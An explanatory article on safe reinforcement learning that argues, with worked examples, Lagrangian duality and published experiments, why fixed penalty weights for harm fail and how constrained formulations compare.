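# Why a fixed penalty for harm cannot guarantee safety while an agent learns, and what constraints change

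## What is a fixed reward-penalty trade-off, and what is the case against it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and it learns to favour the actions that brought more reward. The method suits tasks that are easier to judge than to write instructions for. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go better than any human, move robot hands and choose what people see on social media.

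Rewarding an agent only for its task does not make it careful. A warehouse robot rewarded only for speed will pass close to people if that is the fastest route. The simplest correction is to subtract a penalty each time the agent does something unsafe, multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses before training and never changes. This is a fixed reward-penalty trade-off, or fixed penalty. In the 2019 OpenAI paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued that a fixed penalty is the wrong way to make a learning agent safe and that designers should state safety as a constraint. Part of their argument is about the difficulty of choosing the weight. The rest is about what happens while the agent is still learning, and it would hold even if the designer knew the perfect weight.

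### Reward, cost and two ways of combining them

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions: for each state of the environment, the policy gives the probability of each available action. One run of the policy from start to finish is an episode. Add up the rewards over an episode, average that total over all the episodes the policy could produce, and the result is the policy's return:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big]$$

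Here π is the policy and r_t is the reward at step t. Cost is a second, separate signal that records unsafe events. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks built by Ray and his co-authors, the cost c_t is by default 1 if the robot has just done something unsafe, such as rolling into a danger zone or knocking a fragile object, and 0 otherwise. The expected cost J_c(π) has the same form as the return, with c_t in place of r_t. Under this scoring, it is the average number of unsafe steps per episode.

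A fixed penalty trains the agent on r_t − λc_t at every step, where λ is the penalty weight. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, this amounts to

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$$

The same identity holds for discounted totals, in which later steps count for less, as long as reward and cost share one discount rate, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out. The constrained alternative keeps the two quantities apart:

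$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

The limit d is the largest expected cost the designer will accept. A policy that stays within this limit is feasible, and the agent's task is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. Researchers call this set-up a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent whose next state depends only on its current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit.

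Whether the designer uses a fixed penalty or a limit, they have to supply a reward function and a cost function, and a badly written cost function undermines both approaches. A penalty weight sets how much reward the agent should give up to avoid one unsafe step, while a limit sets how many unsafe events are allowed. Ray and colleagues set the limit, d, to 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a robot could spend on average one step in forty doing something unsafe. People who know nothing about the learning algorithm can debate whether that is too many. They could not debate a weight of 0.3 in the same way, because its effect depends on how much reward the unsafe shortcuts bring. People still have to choose the limit, because it can't be derived mathematically.

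The limit also applies to an average, so a policy with 50 unsafe steps in half its episodes and none in the other half satisfies d = 25 exactly. Wachi and colleagues compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint, and some are far stricter than a limit on expected cost, such as requiring every step to meet its threshold with certainty. The expected-cost form is among the most popular, partly because cost then has the same mathematical structure as return, so the same tools apply.

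### The car and the collision fine

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the paper, illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. Under a fixed penalty, the designer sets the fine at the start and never changes it. If the pay per trip is high enough, the car may earn more by driving recklessly, even after fines.

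An invented example shows how easily this happens. Suppose that in ten days a careful policy completes 60 trips with one collision, and a reckless policy completes 100 trips with ten. At $10 a trip and a $50 fine per collision, careful driving earns $550 and reckless driving $500, so training favours the careful policy. If the pay rises to $20 a trip and the fine stays the same, careful driving earns $1,150 and reckless driving $1,500. Training now favours the reckless policy, which has ten times as many collisions, even though the roads are the same and nobody has become more tolerant of collisions.

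Under the constrained approach, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate, say one in ten days, but not the fine. The training procedure raises the fine for as long as the car collides too often. At the higher pay, reckless driving brings in an extra $800 from trips but causes nine extra collisions, so the fine has to exceed about $89 before careful driving earns more. The designer never needs to know that figure. In OpenAI's words, "we pick outcomes", and the algorithm works out the trade-offs.

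The $89 came from four invented numbers, the trips and collisions for each of the two driving styles. For a real car, nobody has these numbers before the car has driven.

### What Ray, Achiam and Amodei claim

Ray and colleagues argue against the fixed penalty in one paragraph of their 2019 paper. They consider a designer who wants a single reward function to make an agent avoid hazards, and who must therefore choose a trade-off between reward for the task and a penalty for coming near hazards. They find two problems with this approach.

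One objection to a fixed weight is that there is "no invertible map between 'desired safety specification' and 'correct trade-off parameter'" that the designer could check before running the learning algorithm. The designer can't calculate which weight would achieve a given specification, such as one collision in ten days, or how safe the agent would be under a given weight. The designer therefore has to guess. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too severe a penalty may produce one that learns nothing.

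This claim is narrower than it may seem because it concerns what can be checked beforehand. Ray and colleagues do not deny that weights and safety levels are related. A designer could train twenty agents, each with a different weight, measure the expected cost of each, and chart the results. But the designer would have the chart only after all twenty agents had learned and done whatever damage they did along the way, and it would hold only for that task and reward function. The pay rise in the car example, for instance, would make the chart useless.

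Ray and colleagues say that a fixed trade-off "does not account for a requirement to satisfy safety requirements throughout training", even if its optimal policy avoids hazards. The right weight guarantees only that the best policy is safe, and the agent reaches that policy, if at all, at the end of training. Before then, it runs a long series of worse policies in the same environment, beginning with one that is close to random. In OpenAI's example, a factory robot arm that is learning to assemble widgets may flail about at first and could hit somebody standing nearby.

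How much this matters depends on where the agent trains. A crash in a simulator does no harm, and most reinforcement learning has happened in simulators. Ray and colleagues concede this but expect training to move into the real world, because they doubt that simulators will capture very complex systems, or people, well enough. A designer who can train entirely in simulation and then freeze the policy can set aside the claim about training, but still has to find the right weight for the penalty.

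The paper cites three earlier studies, one of them co-authored by Achiam, as evidence that both problems occur in practice, but it does not test for them itself. Its Safety Gym experiments compare agents trained on reward alone with agents trained by constrained algorithms, and include no agent with a fixed, non-zero penalty weight. An agent that ignores cost is in effect a fixed-penalty agent with λ = 0, so its high costs illustrate a penalty that is too small, but only in the most extreme case. The 2019 paper therefore states the argument most clearly, but most of the relevant measurements are in other studies.

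### A remedy in two steps

Ray and colleagues say that a single choice resolves both problems: to formulate safety requirements as constraints "and to attain constraint-satisfying exploration". Formulating the constraints and satisfying them during exploration are two different tasks.

Writing J_c ≤ d changes the problem statement. The designer no longer has to guess the weight, which answers the claim about the weight. But the constraint does not protect the people near the robot arm during learning, because it only defines which policies count as acceptable answers, and a learning algorithm may run any number of unacceptable policies before it finds an acceptable one. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the CMDP framework alone offers no method for keeping the agent within its constraints while it explores, or for measuring how well it does so.

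Constraint-satisfying exploration means that every policy the agent runs, including the first, meets the constraint. This requires a particular kind of algorithm and probably some knowledge of the environment before learning begins. It would solve the problem of safety during training almost by definition, but how to achieve it, and how closely it can be achieved, are open questions.

In OpenAI's car example, the designer raises the fine if the car is having too many fender-benders. This procedure can find the right fine without anyone having to guess it, but the car can have many fender-benders before that happens. The example therefore supports constraints as an answer to the claim about the weight, but not to the claim about training.

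Ray and colleagues separately report the expected cost of the policy at the end of training and the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, an agent whose average training episode stayed within the limit has a cost rate of at most 0.025. An agent's final policy can meet the limit even if its cost rate during training was far above 0.025.

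### Where the argument came from

The constrained problem is older than the worry about learning agents. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. According to Routledge, which sells it, the book covers a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and optimises one while keeping the others within set bounds. One of its worked cases is the control of flow and service in a queue. There, an engineer has to decide how many lost messages are tolerable, but doesn't have to decide how many a millisecond of delay is worth.

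Altman's main tools include linear programming and dynamic programming, which in their standard form compute a policy from a known description of the system. When that description is available, the controller does not need to learn by making mistakes, which partly explains why the formalism does not address safety during learning.

Research on this question is known as safe exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) defines exploration as taking actions that look less than ideal on present knowledge but teach the agent about its environment. Exploration is dangerous because the agent does not yet understand what those actions do. Common methods pick actions at random or treat untried actions optimistically, with no attempt to avoid disaster. A hard-coded override is often enough in practice. For example, a robot helicopter that comes too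 near the ground stops following its policy and climbs. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designer knows them all, but doubt that it can work for an agent that runs a power grid. One of the more general approaches they list uses separate functions for safety and performance, and tries to satisfy constraints on the safety function with high probability. Three years later, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed making constraints the field's standard formalism.

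Their reason for that promotion comes from system safety, the engineering discipline of preventing accidents. They cite a textbook on safety-critical systems, a primer from the System Safety Society and NASA's general safety requirements for the view that making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) repeats the two claims almost word for word and explains the connection. Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers work with safety requirements, which are conditions that a system must meet before anyone may regard its risks as under control. Such a requirement sets a limit without specifying how much output would make up for an accident.

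Ray and colleagues add that safety generally has a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A limit captures this, since the agent gains nothing by going below d, whereas a fixed penalty weighs every unit of cost equally. The argument is convincing for a robot's brief incursions into a marked zone, but much less so for car collisions, where one a year is plainly better than two. For collisions, the case for a limit has to rest on the difficulty of choosing the penalty's weight.

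*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists a method that trains on reward minus a fixed multiple of cost among the current alternatives. A related family of methods penalizes only cost above the limit d, but the weight is still a problem. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties of this type typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the weight grows without bound, and in practice the weight often has to be large or tuned to the problem, which can make learning noisy and the agent too cautious.

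## Can the right penalty weight be worked out from the safety requirement?

The claim that there is "no invertible map" between a safety specification and a penalty weight can be read in two ways. An invertible map pairs inputs with outputs one to one, so the output determines the input. Read literally, the claim means that weights and expected costs do not pair up this way, because several weights lead to the same cost and some costs result from no weight. The second reading is that, even if every cost limit has its own weight, the designer cannot find that weight before solving the problem. Ray and colleagues combine the two in one sentence. The literal claim is true of only some problems. The second claim is true far more widely, and the case against fixed penalties depends mostly on it.

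### Three routes across a warehouse

Suppose a robot can cross a warehouse by three routes. Route A goes round the edge, route B cuts through a corner where people sometimes work, and route C goes straight through the middle of them. Under a fixed penalty, each route's score is its return minus λ times its average number of unsafe steps per crossing, and a fully trained robot takes the route with the highest score.

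| Route | Return | Cost | Score at λ = 0.05 | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| B | 8 | 20 | 7 | **4** | 0 |
| C | 10 | 40 | **8** | 2 | −6 |

Route B scores higher than C when 8 − 20λ exceeds 10 − 40λ, which is when λ is above 0.1. Route A scores higher than B when λ is above 0.3. The penalised optimum is therefore C for weights below 0.1, B for weights between 0.1 and 0.3, and A for anything higher.

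If the limit is 10, route A is well within it, while B and C both exceed it. But the robot can do better than always taking A, because a policy may choose at random. If the robot picks A or B with equal chance before each crossing, its return is 5 and its expected cost is 10, exactly at the limit. Mixing A with C would be worse, because the robot could take C only a quarter of the time, for a return of 4. The even mixture of A and B is therefore the constrained optimum. Half of its crossings still contain 20 unsafe steps, which the limit allows because it applies only to the average.

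No weight reliably produces this mixture. At a weight of 0.29 the robot always takes B and has a cost of 20, and at 0.31 it always takes A and has a cost of 0. At exactly 0.3, route A scores 2, route B scores 8 − 6 = 2, and every mixture of the two also scores 2. The even mixture is then optimal, but so is always taking B, which has twice the permitted cost.

In this problem, the literal claim is true in both directions. As the weight rises, the cost drops from 40 to 20 and then to 0. Every weight between 0.1 and 0.3 gives a cost of 20, and only a weight of 0.3, where A and B tie, can give a cost of 10. In the other direction, the best policy for any limit between 0 and 20 is a mixture of A and B, and such a mixture is optimal under a penalty only when the weight is 0.3. Limits of 5, 10 and 15 all share that weight, so a designer who knew the weight could not recover the limit.

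The staircase arises because the robot has only three routes. Suppose instead that it can adjust its speed as finely as it likes, and that the best return it can get at expected cost c is 2√c. Going faster always pays, but each extra unsafe step brings in less than the last. The robot then maximises 2√c − λc, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} = \lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{1}{\lambda^2}$$

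Every weight now leads to exactly one cost, and every limit has exactly one weight, so the literal claim is false. A limit of 10, for example, calls for a weight of 1/√10, or about 0.316. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally, proves the general result. In a convex problem, where the objective and constraint functions never curve downward, there is a weight at which the constrained optimum is also a penalised optimum. That penalised optimum is unique if the objective is strictly convex.

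Even so, the designer of the speed-adjusting robot could not have found 0.316 in advance, because it came from the curve 2√c, which nobody knows before training.

### How the weight depends on everything else

If all the rewards in the three-route example are doubled, like the pay per trip in the car example, the returns become 4, 16 and 20 and the costs stay the same. Route B now scores higher than C once λ exceeds 0.2, and A scores higher than B only once λ exceeds 0.6. A weight of 0.4, which used to send the robot round the edge, now sends it through the corner where people work, with 20 unsafe steps per crossing. The constrained optimum is still an even mixture of A and B.

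Multiplying every reward by some factor multiplies the right weight by the same factor. If speed is finely adjustable and the weight is left unchanged, doubling the rewards quadruples the cost. The best return becomes 4√c and the resulting cost becomes 4/λ², so the weight of 0.316 that gave a cost of 10 now gives 40. Engineers often rescale rewards to make training more stable, so they may not realize the change affects safety.

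Ramirez and colleagues write that a coefficient "has no meaning on its own". It sets how much one quantity matters relative to others that may have different units, such as parcels delivered and steps taken too close to a person. If there are several constraints, the designer has to choose all their coefficients together.

The right weight also depends on the environment, and making the environment safer can lead the robot to behave less safely. Suppose the original rewards apply and the manager moves some shelves, so that route B has 15 unsafe steps instead of 20. Route B now beats A for every weight below 0.4. A robot trained with a weight of 0.35 would have taken route A before the change, with no unsafe steps, but now takes route B, with 15. Under a limit of 10, the same change would have raised the best return from 5 to 6 and left the expected number of unsafe steps at 10.

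*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) states that the weights that bring the penalised problem close to the constrained one depend on the transition probabilities, or how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the designer doesn't know these probabilities. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) observes that tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself, even for an expert.

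### The price of the limit

The weight of 0.3 in the route example is the extra return the robot could earn if the designer relaxed the limit by one unsafe step. If the limit rises from 10 to 11, the robot can take route B 55% of the time instead of 50%, which raises its return from 5 to 5.3. Each further step adds another 0.3 until the limit reaches 20. Beyond that, the robot mixes B with C, and each extra step adds only 0.1. Above 40, the limit no longer restrains the robot, so relaxing it adds nothing.

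The right penalty weight for a safety limit is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, written λ*, which economists call a shadow price. Setting a limit therefore implies a penalty weight, but its value depends on what the agent could gain by being less careful.

Finding λ* is an optimisation problem in its own right. For any weight λ, define

$$q(\lambda) = \max_{\pi}\;\big[\,J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\,\big]$$

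This is the penalised problem with a constant, λd, added to the score. The constant does not change which policy is best, so a robot trained with a fixed penalty behaves the same whatever limit the designer has in mind. A policy within the limit has J_c − d at or below zero, so its bracket is at least as large as its return. q(λ) is therefore never smaller than the constrained optimum. The lowest value of q gives the tightest upper bound on that optimum, and the weight that achieves it is λ*. Searching for this weight is called solving the dual problem.

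For the three routes and a limit of 10, q(λ) is the largest of 2 + 10λ, 8 − 10λ and 10 − 30λ. Its minimum is 5, at λ = 0.3, where the first two expressions are equal. The constrained optimum also has a return of 5, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the two values, is zero.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for constrained problems of this kind in general, provided that the rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin (Slater's condition). The result isn't obvious, because return is not a concave function of the policy, and without concavity the dual usually gives only a bound on the best achievable return.

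The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward, and cost is calculated the same way. If two sets of frequencies are achievable, some policy also achieves any weighted average of them, and its return and cost are averaged in the same proportions. The curve of best achievable return against the cost limit therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points, because averaging the policies at those points would give a higher return. This shape is enough to close the gap.

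The same frequencies give a way to calculate λ*, if the designer knows how the environment behaves. Write x(s,a) for the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later times discounted by a factor γ. The constrained problem becomes

$$\max_{x \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le d$$

$$\sum_{a} x(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \quad\text{for every state } s$$

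Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′,a′) is the probability of arriving there after taking action a′ in state s′. The second line requires visits to a state to equal starts there plus arrivals. Everything is linear in x, so this is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) call the equivalence well known and credit it to Altman's 1999 book.

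Every linear programme has a dual, whose solution assigns a weight to each constraint, and the weight on the cost constraint is λ*. Altman showed in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the two programmes have the same optimal value under appropriate conditions. So when the model is known, the designer can calculate the right penalty weight from the cost limit before the agent starts acting.

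This is an exception to the claim about timing, but it does little to help a designer who wants to use a fixed penalty. Even when the designer knows P, the calculation that gives the weight also gives the optimal frequencies x. Dividing x(s,a) by the total for state s gives the probability that the best policy takes action a there, so a designer who can calculate the weight this way doesn't need it to find the policy.

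A more useful exception is that a designer can sometimes find a weight that is large enough, though not the right one. Suppose the designer of the warehouse robot knows only that route A has a return of 2 and no unsafe steps, and that no policy can earn more than 10. Since q(λ*) equals the constrained optimum, and q is at least as large as the bracket for any particular policy,

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J_r^{\max} - J_r(\pi_{\text{safe}})}{d - J_c(\pi_{\text{safe}})} = \frac{10 - 2}{10 - 0} = 0.8$$

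Every weight above λ* has a penalised optimum within the limit, because raising the weight never raises the cost of the optimum. The designer can therefore choose 0.9 before training and be sure that the best policy is safe. However, the robot then always takes route A and earns 2 instead of 5. In a realistic task, the designer's upper bound on the return would probably be very loose, which would make the weight enormous and bring back the danger that the agent learns nothing.

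### Why the exact weight can still give an unsafe policy

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) sets out an argument that it then calls "seriously flawed". The argument is that, when the duality gap is zero, one can obtain λ*, fix it, and train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on the penalised reward.

The flaw is that the theorem proves two numbers are equal but doesn't identify a policy, which is what a designer needs. In the route example, both numbers are 5. The even mixture of A and B achieves q(0.3) = 5, with a return of 5 and a cost exactly at the limit. Always taking B also achieves it, because its return of 8 is reduced by a penalty of 0.3 × (20 − 10) = 3 for breaking the limit. So does always taking A, which has a return of 2 and a credit of 3 for the unsafe steps it was allowed but didn't take. All three score the same on the penalised reward,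 so training on that reward doesn't favour any of them.

This always happens when the constrained optimum has to randomise. An ordinary Markov decision process, with a single reward and no constraints, always has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it never chooses at random. The penalised problem is of this kind, so it has a deterministic optimum at λ*. If no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem, that optimum is a wrong answer. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state that every constrained optimum is also a penalised optimum at λ*, but the reverse need not hold. The shortcut works only when the penalised problem has a single optimum.

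The blog post's example has two states, left and right, and only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right stays there and scores 1 on both the main reward and a second reward, whose average must not fall below zero. An agent that starts on the left can stay and score 0 on both, or cross, which adds 1 to the main reward and subtracts 1 from the second. Suppose three quarters of runs start on the left. The best policy that meets the constraint crosses in a third of those runs and has an average main reward of 0.5. The best deterministic policy that meets it never crosses, and averages 0.25.

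At a weight of 1, the agent's gain from crossing cancels its loss, so all policies tie. The right weight is still 1 whenever more than half but not all of the runs start on the left. Over that range, the right probability of crossing falls from nearly one to nearly zero, so in this problem the designer can't work out what the agent should do from the weight.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a more practical case, in which a robot must monitor two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each, and as much of the rest as possible at a hub between them. From the hub it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the hub. The robot can solve this by choosing between its available moves with equal probability, since it then spends a third of its time in each region and a third at the hub.

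Suppose each region has a weight for time spent there, and time at the hub is worth 1. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to the hub at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot stays in that region permanently. If both weights are 1, time is worth the same everywhere, so every policy is optimal and the robot has nothing to learn from.

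The same four researchers wrote this paper and the 2019 proof of zero duality gap. The 2019 paper calls the constrained and penalised problems equivalent in the sense that they have the same set of best trade-offs, while the later paper opens by denying that the formulations are equivalent. Both claims are correct, because a solver that finds one penalised optimum may still return the wrong policy even though the trade-offs coincide. The later paper avoids this problem with a method in which the agent keeps track of the multiplier and switches between policies as it runs.

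How much a tie matters depends on what the designer wants. If the designer only needs to stay within the limit, a weight slightly above λ* is enough and loses only return (3 out of a possible 5 in the warehouse). A weight slightly below λ* gives a cost of 20 instead of 10. Small errors in the weight therefore make large differences to the cost, and designers seldom know λ* to begin with.

Replacing task reward minus a multiple of cost with some other reward does not avoid the problem in general. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) study a class of problems that includes constrained Markov decision processes. They show that no stationary reward, one that depends only on the state and action and never changes over time, can express this class.

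The reward hypothesis, associated with Richard Sutton, is the claim that reward functions can describe all goals and purposes. Ray and colleagues appeal to it when they argue that cost functions can express a very wide range of constraints. The result contradicts the stronger version of the hypothesis, that one fixed reward is enough for any task, but it does not contradict their use of it, because they keep the reward and the cost separate.

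### When the agent may not choose at random

So far, the robot has been free to randomise, but its operator may not allow that. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that random choices are hard to justify in fields such as autonomous driving, because they make decisions harder to explain and to answer for. A warehouse operator could reasonably object to having to tell a worker that the robot chose the dangerous route at random.

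Now suppose the robot must always take the same route, and add a fourth route, D, with a return of 4 and a cost of 10. With a limit of 10, only A and D are allowed, and D has the higher return, so D is the constrained optimum. Its penalised score is 4 − 10λ, so it scores higher than route A only if λ is below 0.2, and higher than route B only if λ is above 0.4. No weight satisfies both conditions, so no fixed penalty of this form gives D the highest score.

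On a graph of return against cost, the straight line from A to B has a height of 5 at a cost of 10. D has the same cost but a return of 4, so it lies below the line. This means that, for any penalty weight, either A or B scores higher than D on the weighted sum, and maximising that sum never selects D. D did not matter while the robot could randomise, because a mixture of A and B with the same average cost has an average return of 5. Once mixing is forbidden, the lowest value of q(λ) is still 5 but the constrained optimum is 4, so the duality gap is 1.

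Routes like D can also be hard to find. If policies may randomise, checking whether any policy meets a set of constraints is a linear programme. If they must be deterministic, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The blog post proves this by starting from a problem known to be NP-hard, whether a tour can visit every town on a map exactly once and return to the start, and restating it in terms of constraints. Each town becomes a state, each road becomes an action, and the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it leaves the first town. With N towns, the constraints require a total discounted reward of exactly 1/(1 − γ^N). A deterministic policy can achieve that only by returning to the first town every N steps, which means completing the tour.

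A duality gap can also appear when the designer is unsure how the environment behaves and wants the constraint to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability has an upper and a lower bound. The gap is zero when the bounds are equal and positive when they differ.

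### Sines, cosines and neural networks

Ramirez and colleagues give a smooth version of the route D problem, adapted from blog posts by Jonas Degrave and Ira Korshunova. A single number x, between 0 and π/2, stands for a model's parameters. The aim is to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x within a limit:

$$\min_{x \in [0,\,\pi/2]} \cos x \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sin x \le \varepsilon$$

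As x increases, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows. For ε = 0.5, this is π/6, where the cosine is about 0.87. In general, the multiplier is λ* = ε/√(1 − ε²), or about 0.58 when ε = 0.5.

With a fixed penalty weight c, the task is instead to minimise cos x + c sin x. This function arches upwards between 0 and π/2, so its minimum is at one end of the range. Its value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Any weight below 1 therefore gives π/2, where the sine is 1 and the limit has no effect. Any weight above 1 gives 0, which meets the limit but is far more cautious than the limit requires. At exactly 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives π/6.

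Using the correct multiplier makes no difference. For ε = 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.58, which is below 1, so it leads to π/2, where the sine is twice the limit. For ε = 0.8, it is about 1.33, which leads to 0. In the warehouse, the constrained optimum was one of several penalised optima at λ*. In this example, it maximises the penalised objective, which the algorithm is supposed to minimise.

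The fixed penalty fails in the sine-cosine example because only one value of x is allowed. If the designer could choose between 0 and π/2 at random, with equal chance, the average sine would be 0.5, just within the limit, and the average cosine would also be 0.5, much better than 0.87. Mixing removes the dent, just as it made route D irrelevant. So the fact that a neural network's performance is not a convex function of its parameters does not by itself show that fixed penalties fail in this way for neural-network policies. In reinforcement learning with unrestricted policies and a limit on expected cost, such mixtures are always available, and the theorem of Paternain and colleagues guarantees that the constrained optimum is among the penalised optima at λ*. The sine-cosine failure can't occur there, though the problem of ties remains.

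Policies in practice fall between these cases, because a network can represent some policies and not others. Paternain and colleagues prove that if a network can come close to every possible policy, solving the dual problem gives nearly the right value, with a gap proportional to the approximation error. The gap also grows as the agent gives more importance to the distant future. They tested this on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap was effectively zero when they solved each penalised problem exactly, but it grew as they forced the policy to treat larger and larger blocks of the grid alike.

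They also concede that most commonly used networks don't meet their condition. Such a network typically outputs the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. It can make a robot steer straight ahead with some random variation, but it cannot make the robot turn sharply left half the time and sharply right the other half. A policy class that cannot randomise between distinct actions in this way may well have dents in its trade-off curve. The designer could restore mixing by training two networks and picking one at random before each episode, but ordinary training on a penalised reward yields only one.

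The sine-cosine example proves that a fixed penalty can fail at every weight, but it doesn't show how often this happens with trained policies. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a designer can't check for this failure in advance, because finding out whether the trade-off curve has a dent near the limit requires solving the constrained problem.

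## How sensitive are trained systems to the penalty weight?

The warehouse robot in the last section always ended up with the best policy for its penalty weight. A real learning algorithm may not, because it improves the policy in small steps and can get stuck at a poor one. The harm a trained agent causes therefore depends on which policy is best for that weight and on whether training finds it. Experiments that vary the weight measure both effects together, though the results sometimes show which one was responsible.

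### From reckless to motionless

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, to run round a circle of radius 10. The safe area was a strip reaching only 3 units to either side of the centre, so an ant that ran the full circle had to leave it. Each step outside had a cost of 1, and the limit was a cost of 10 per 500-step run. The paper mainly introduces CPO, an algorithm that tries to keep every policy within the limit during training. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents with fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50.

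With a weight of 1, the ants maximised reward but incurred enormous costs. With a weight of 5, they kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. Any useful weight lay between 1 and 5, a range many designers would consider narrow. But the experiment tested only three weights, and neither 2 nor 3 was among them, so we can't tell whether one of those would have worked.

At a penalty weight of 5, the ants probably learned to stay put before they had learned to run. The trade-off between reward and cost doesn't explain why they earned nothing, because an ant can circle inside the strip and earn some reward at almost no cost. The best policy therefore earns something even under a heavy penalty, and these ants hadn't found it. The result fits well with Ray and colleagues' warning that too severe a penalty may produce an agent that learns nothing.

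Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) found a similar collapse in a second robot, the simulated two-legged half-cheetah. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, they trained it to run while keeping its average motor torque below 25%. With a penalty weight of 0.00001, it ran well but used 40.8% torque. With a weight of 0.1, torque fell to 13.9% and the reward to −0.4, which means it had stopped running. They tried no weight in between, though the second is ten thousand times the first.

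ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an attempt to reproduce this result with almost the same settings. In the reproduction, a weight of 1, ten times the weight that had stopped the original robot, still gave a reward of about 1,500 and a torque of 39%, well over the limit. The robot stood still only at weights of 10 and above. The task and the limit were the same, and the main difference was how the two teams had programmed the learning algorithm. The blog suggests that its version restricted how far the policy could change in one update, which may have weakened the penalty. The right weight therefore depends on the software as well as the rewards and the environment, so a designer can't safely copy a weight from a published paper.

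### The same weights on six robots

Tessler and colleagues gave six simulated robots the same 25% torque limit. They compared four fixed penalty weights with one that their algorithm learned during training. Each cell below gives average torque and then reward, with results under the limit in bold.

| Robot | Weight 0 | Weight 0.00001 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
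| Swimmer | 30.4% / 94 | 37.4% / 65 | 32.8% / 17 | **2.4% / 12** | **24% / 73** |
| Walker | **24.6% / 3,364** | 28.4% / 3,199 | **13.6% / 824** | **17.8% / 266** | 25.2% / 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5% / 2,611 | 31.4% / 1,768 | **15.7% / 866** | **14.3% / 329** | 26% / 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% / 617 | 28.1% / 617 | 28.5% / 1,152 | 30.5% / 119 | **24.3% / 606** |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8% / 2,990 | 40.8% / 2,462 | **13.9% / −0.4** | **13.9% / −2.4** | 26.7% / 1,547 |
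| Ant | 36.7% / 1,313 | 35.9% / 1,233 | **16.6% / 1,012** | **16.7% / 957** | **15.2% / 1,032** |

No single weight in the table suits all six robots. At a weight of 0.1, the half-cheetah stopped moving, but the ant met the limit and lost less than a quarter of its reward. The swimmer and the humanoid stayed over the limit.

Some of the differences must come from training rather than from the weight. The humanoid used more torque at a weight of 100 than at 0, although a higher weight can never make the best policy use more torque. The swimmer's torque rose from 30.4% to 37.4% when the weight went from 0 to 0.00001, a change far too small to affect the agent much. The most likely explanation is chance variation between training runs, which makes the smaller gaps in the table hard to interpret.

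The learned weight did clearly better on the swimmer, the humanoid and the half-cheetah, though it slightly exceeded the limit on the half-cheetah. On the ant, its lead over a fixed weight of 0.1 was about 2%. Tessler and colleagues say it is unclear which method was better on the hopper, and they acknowledge that the walker was an exception. On the walker, the agent with no penalty was within the limit and earned almost six times as much as the agent with the learned weight, and a fixed weight of 0.1 also beat the learned one.

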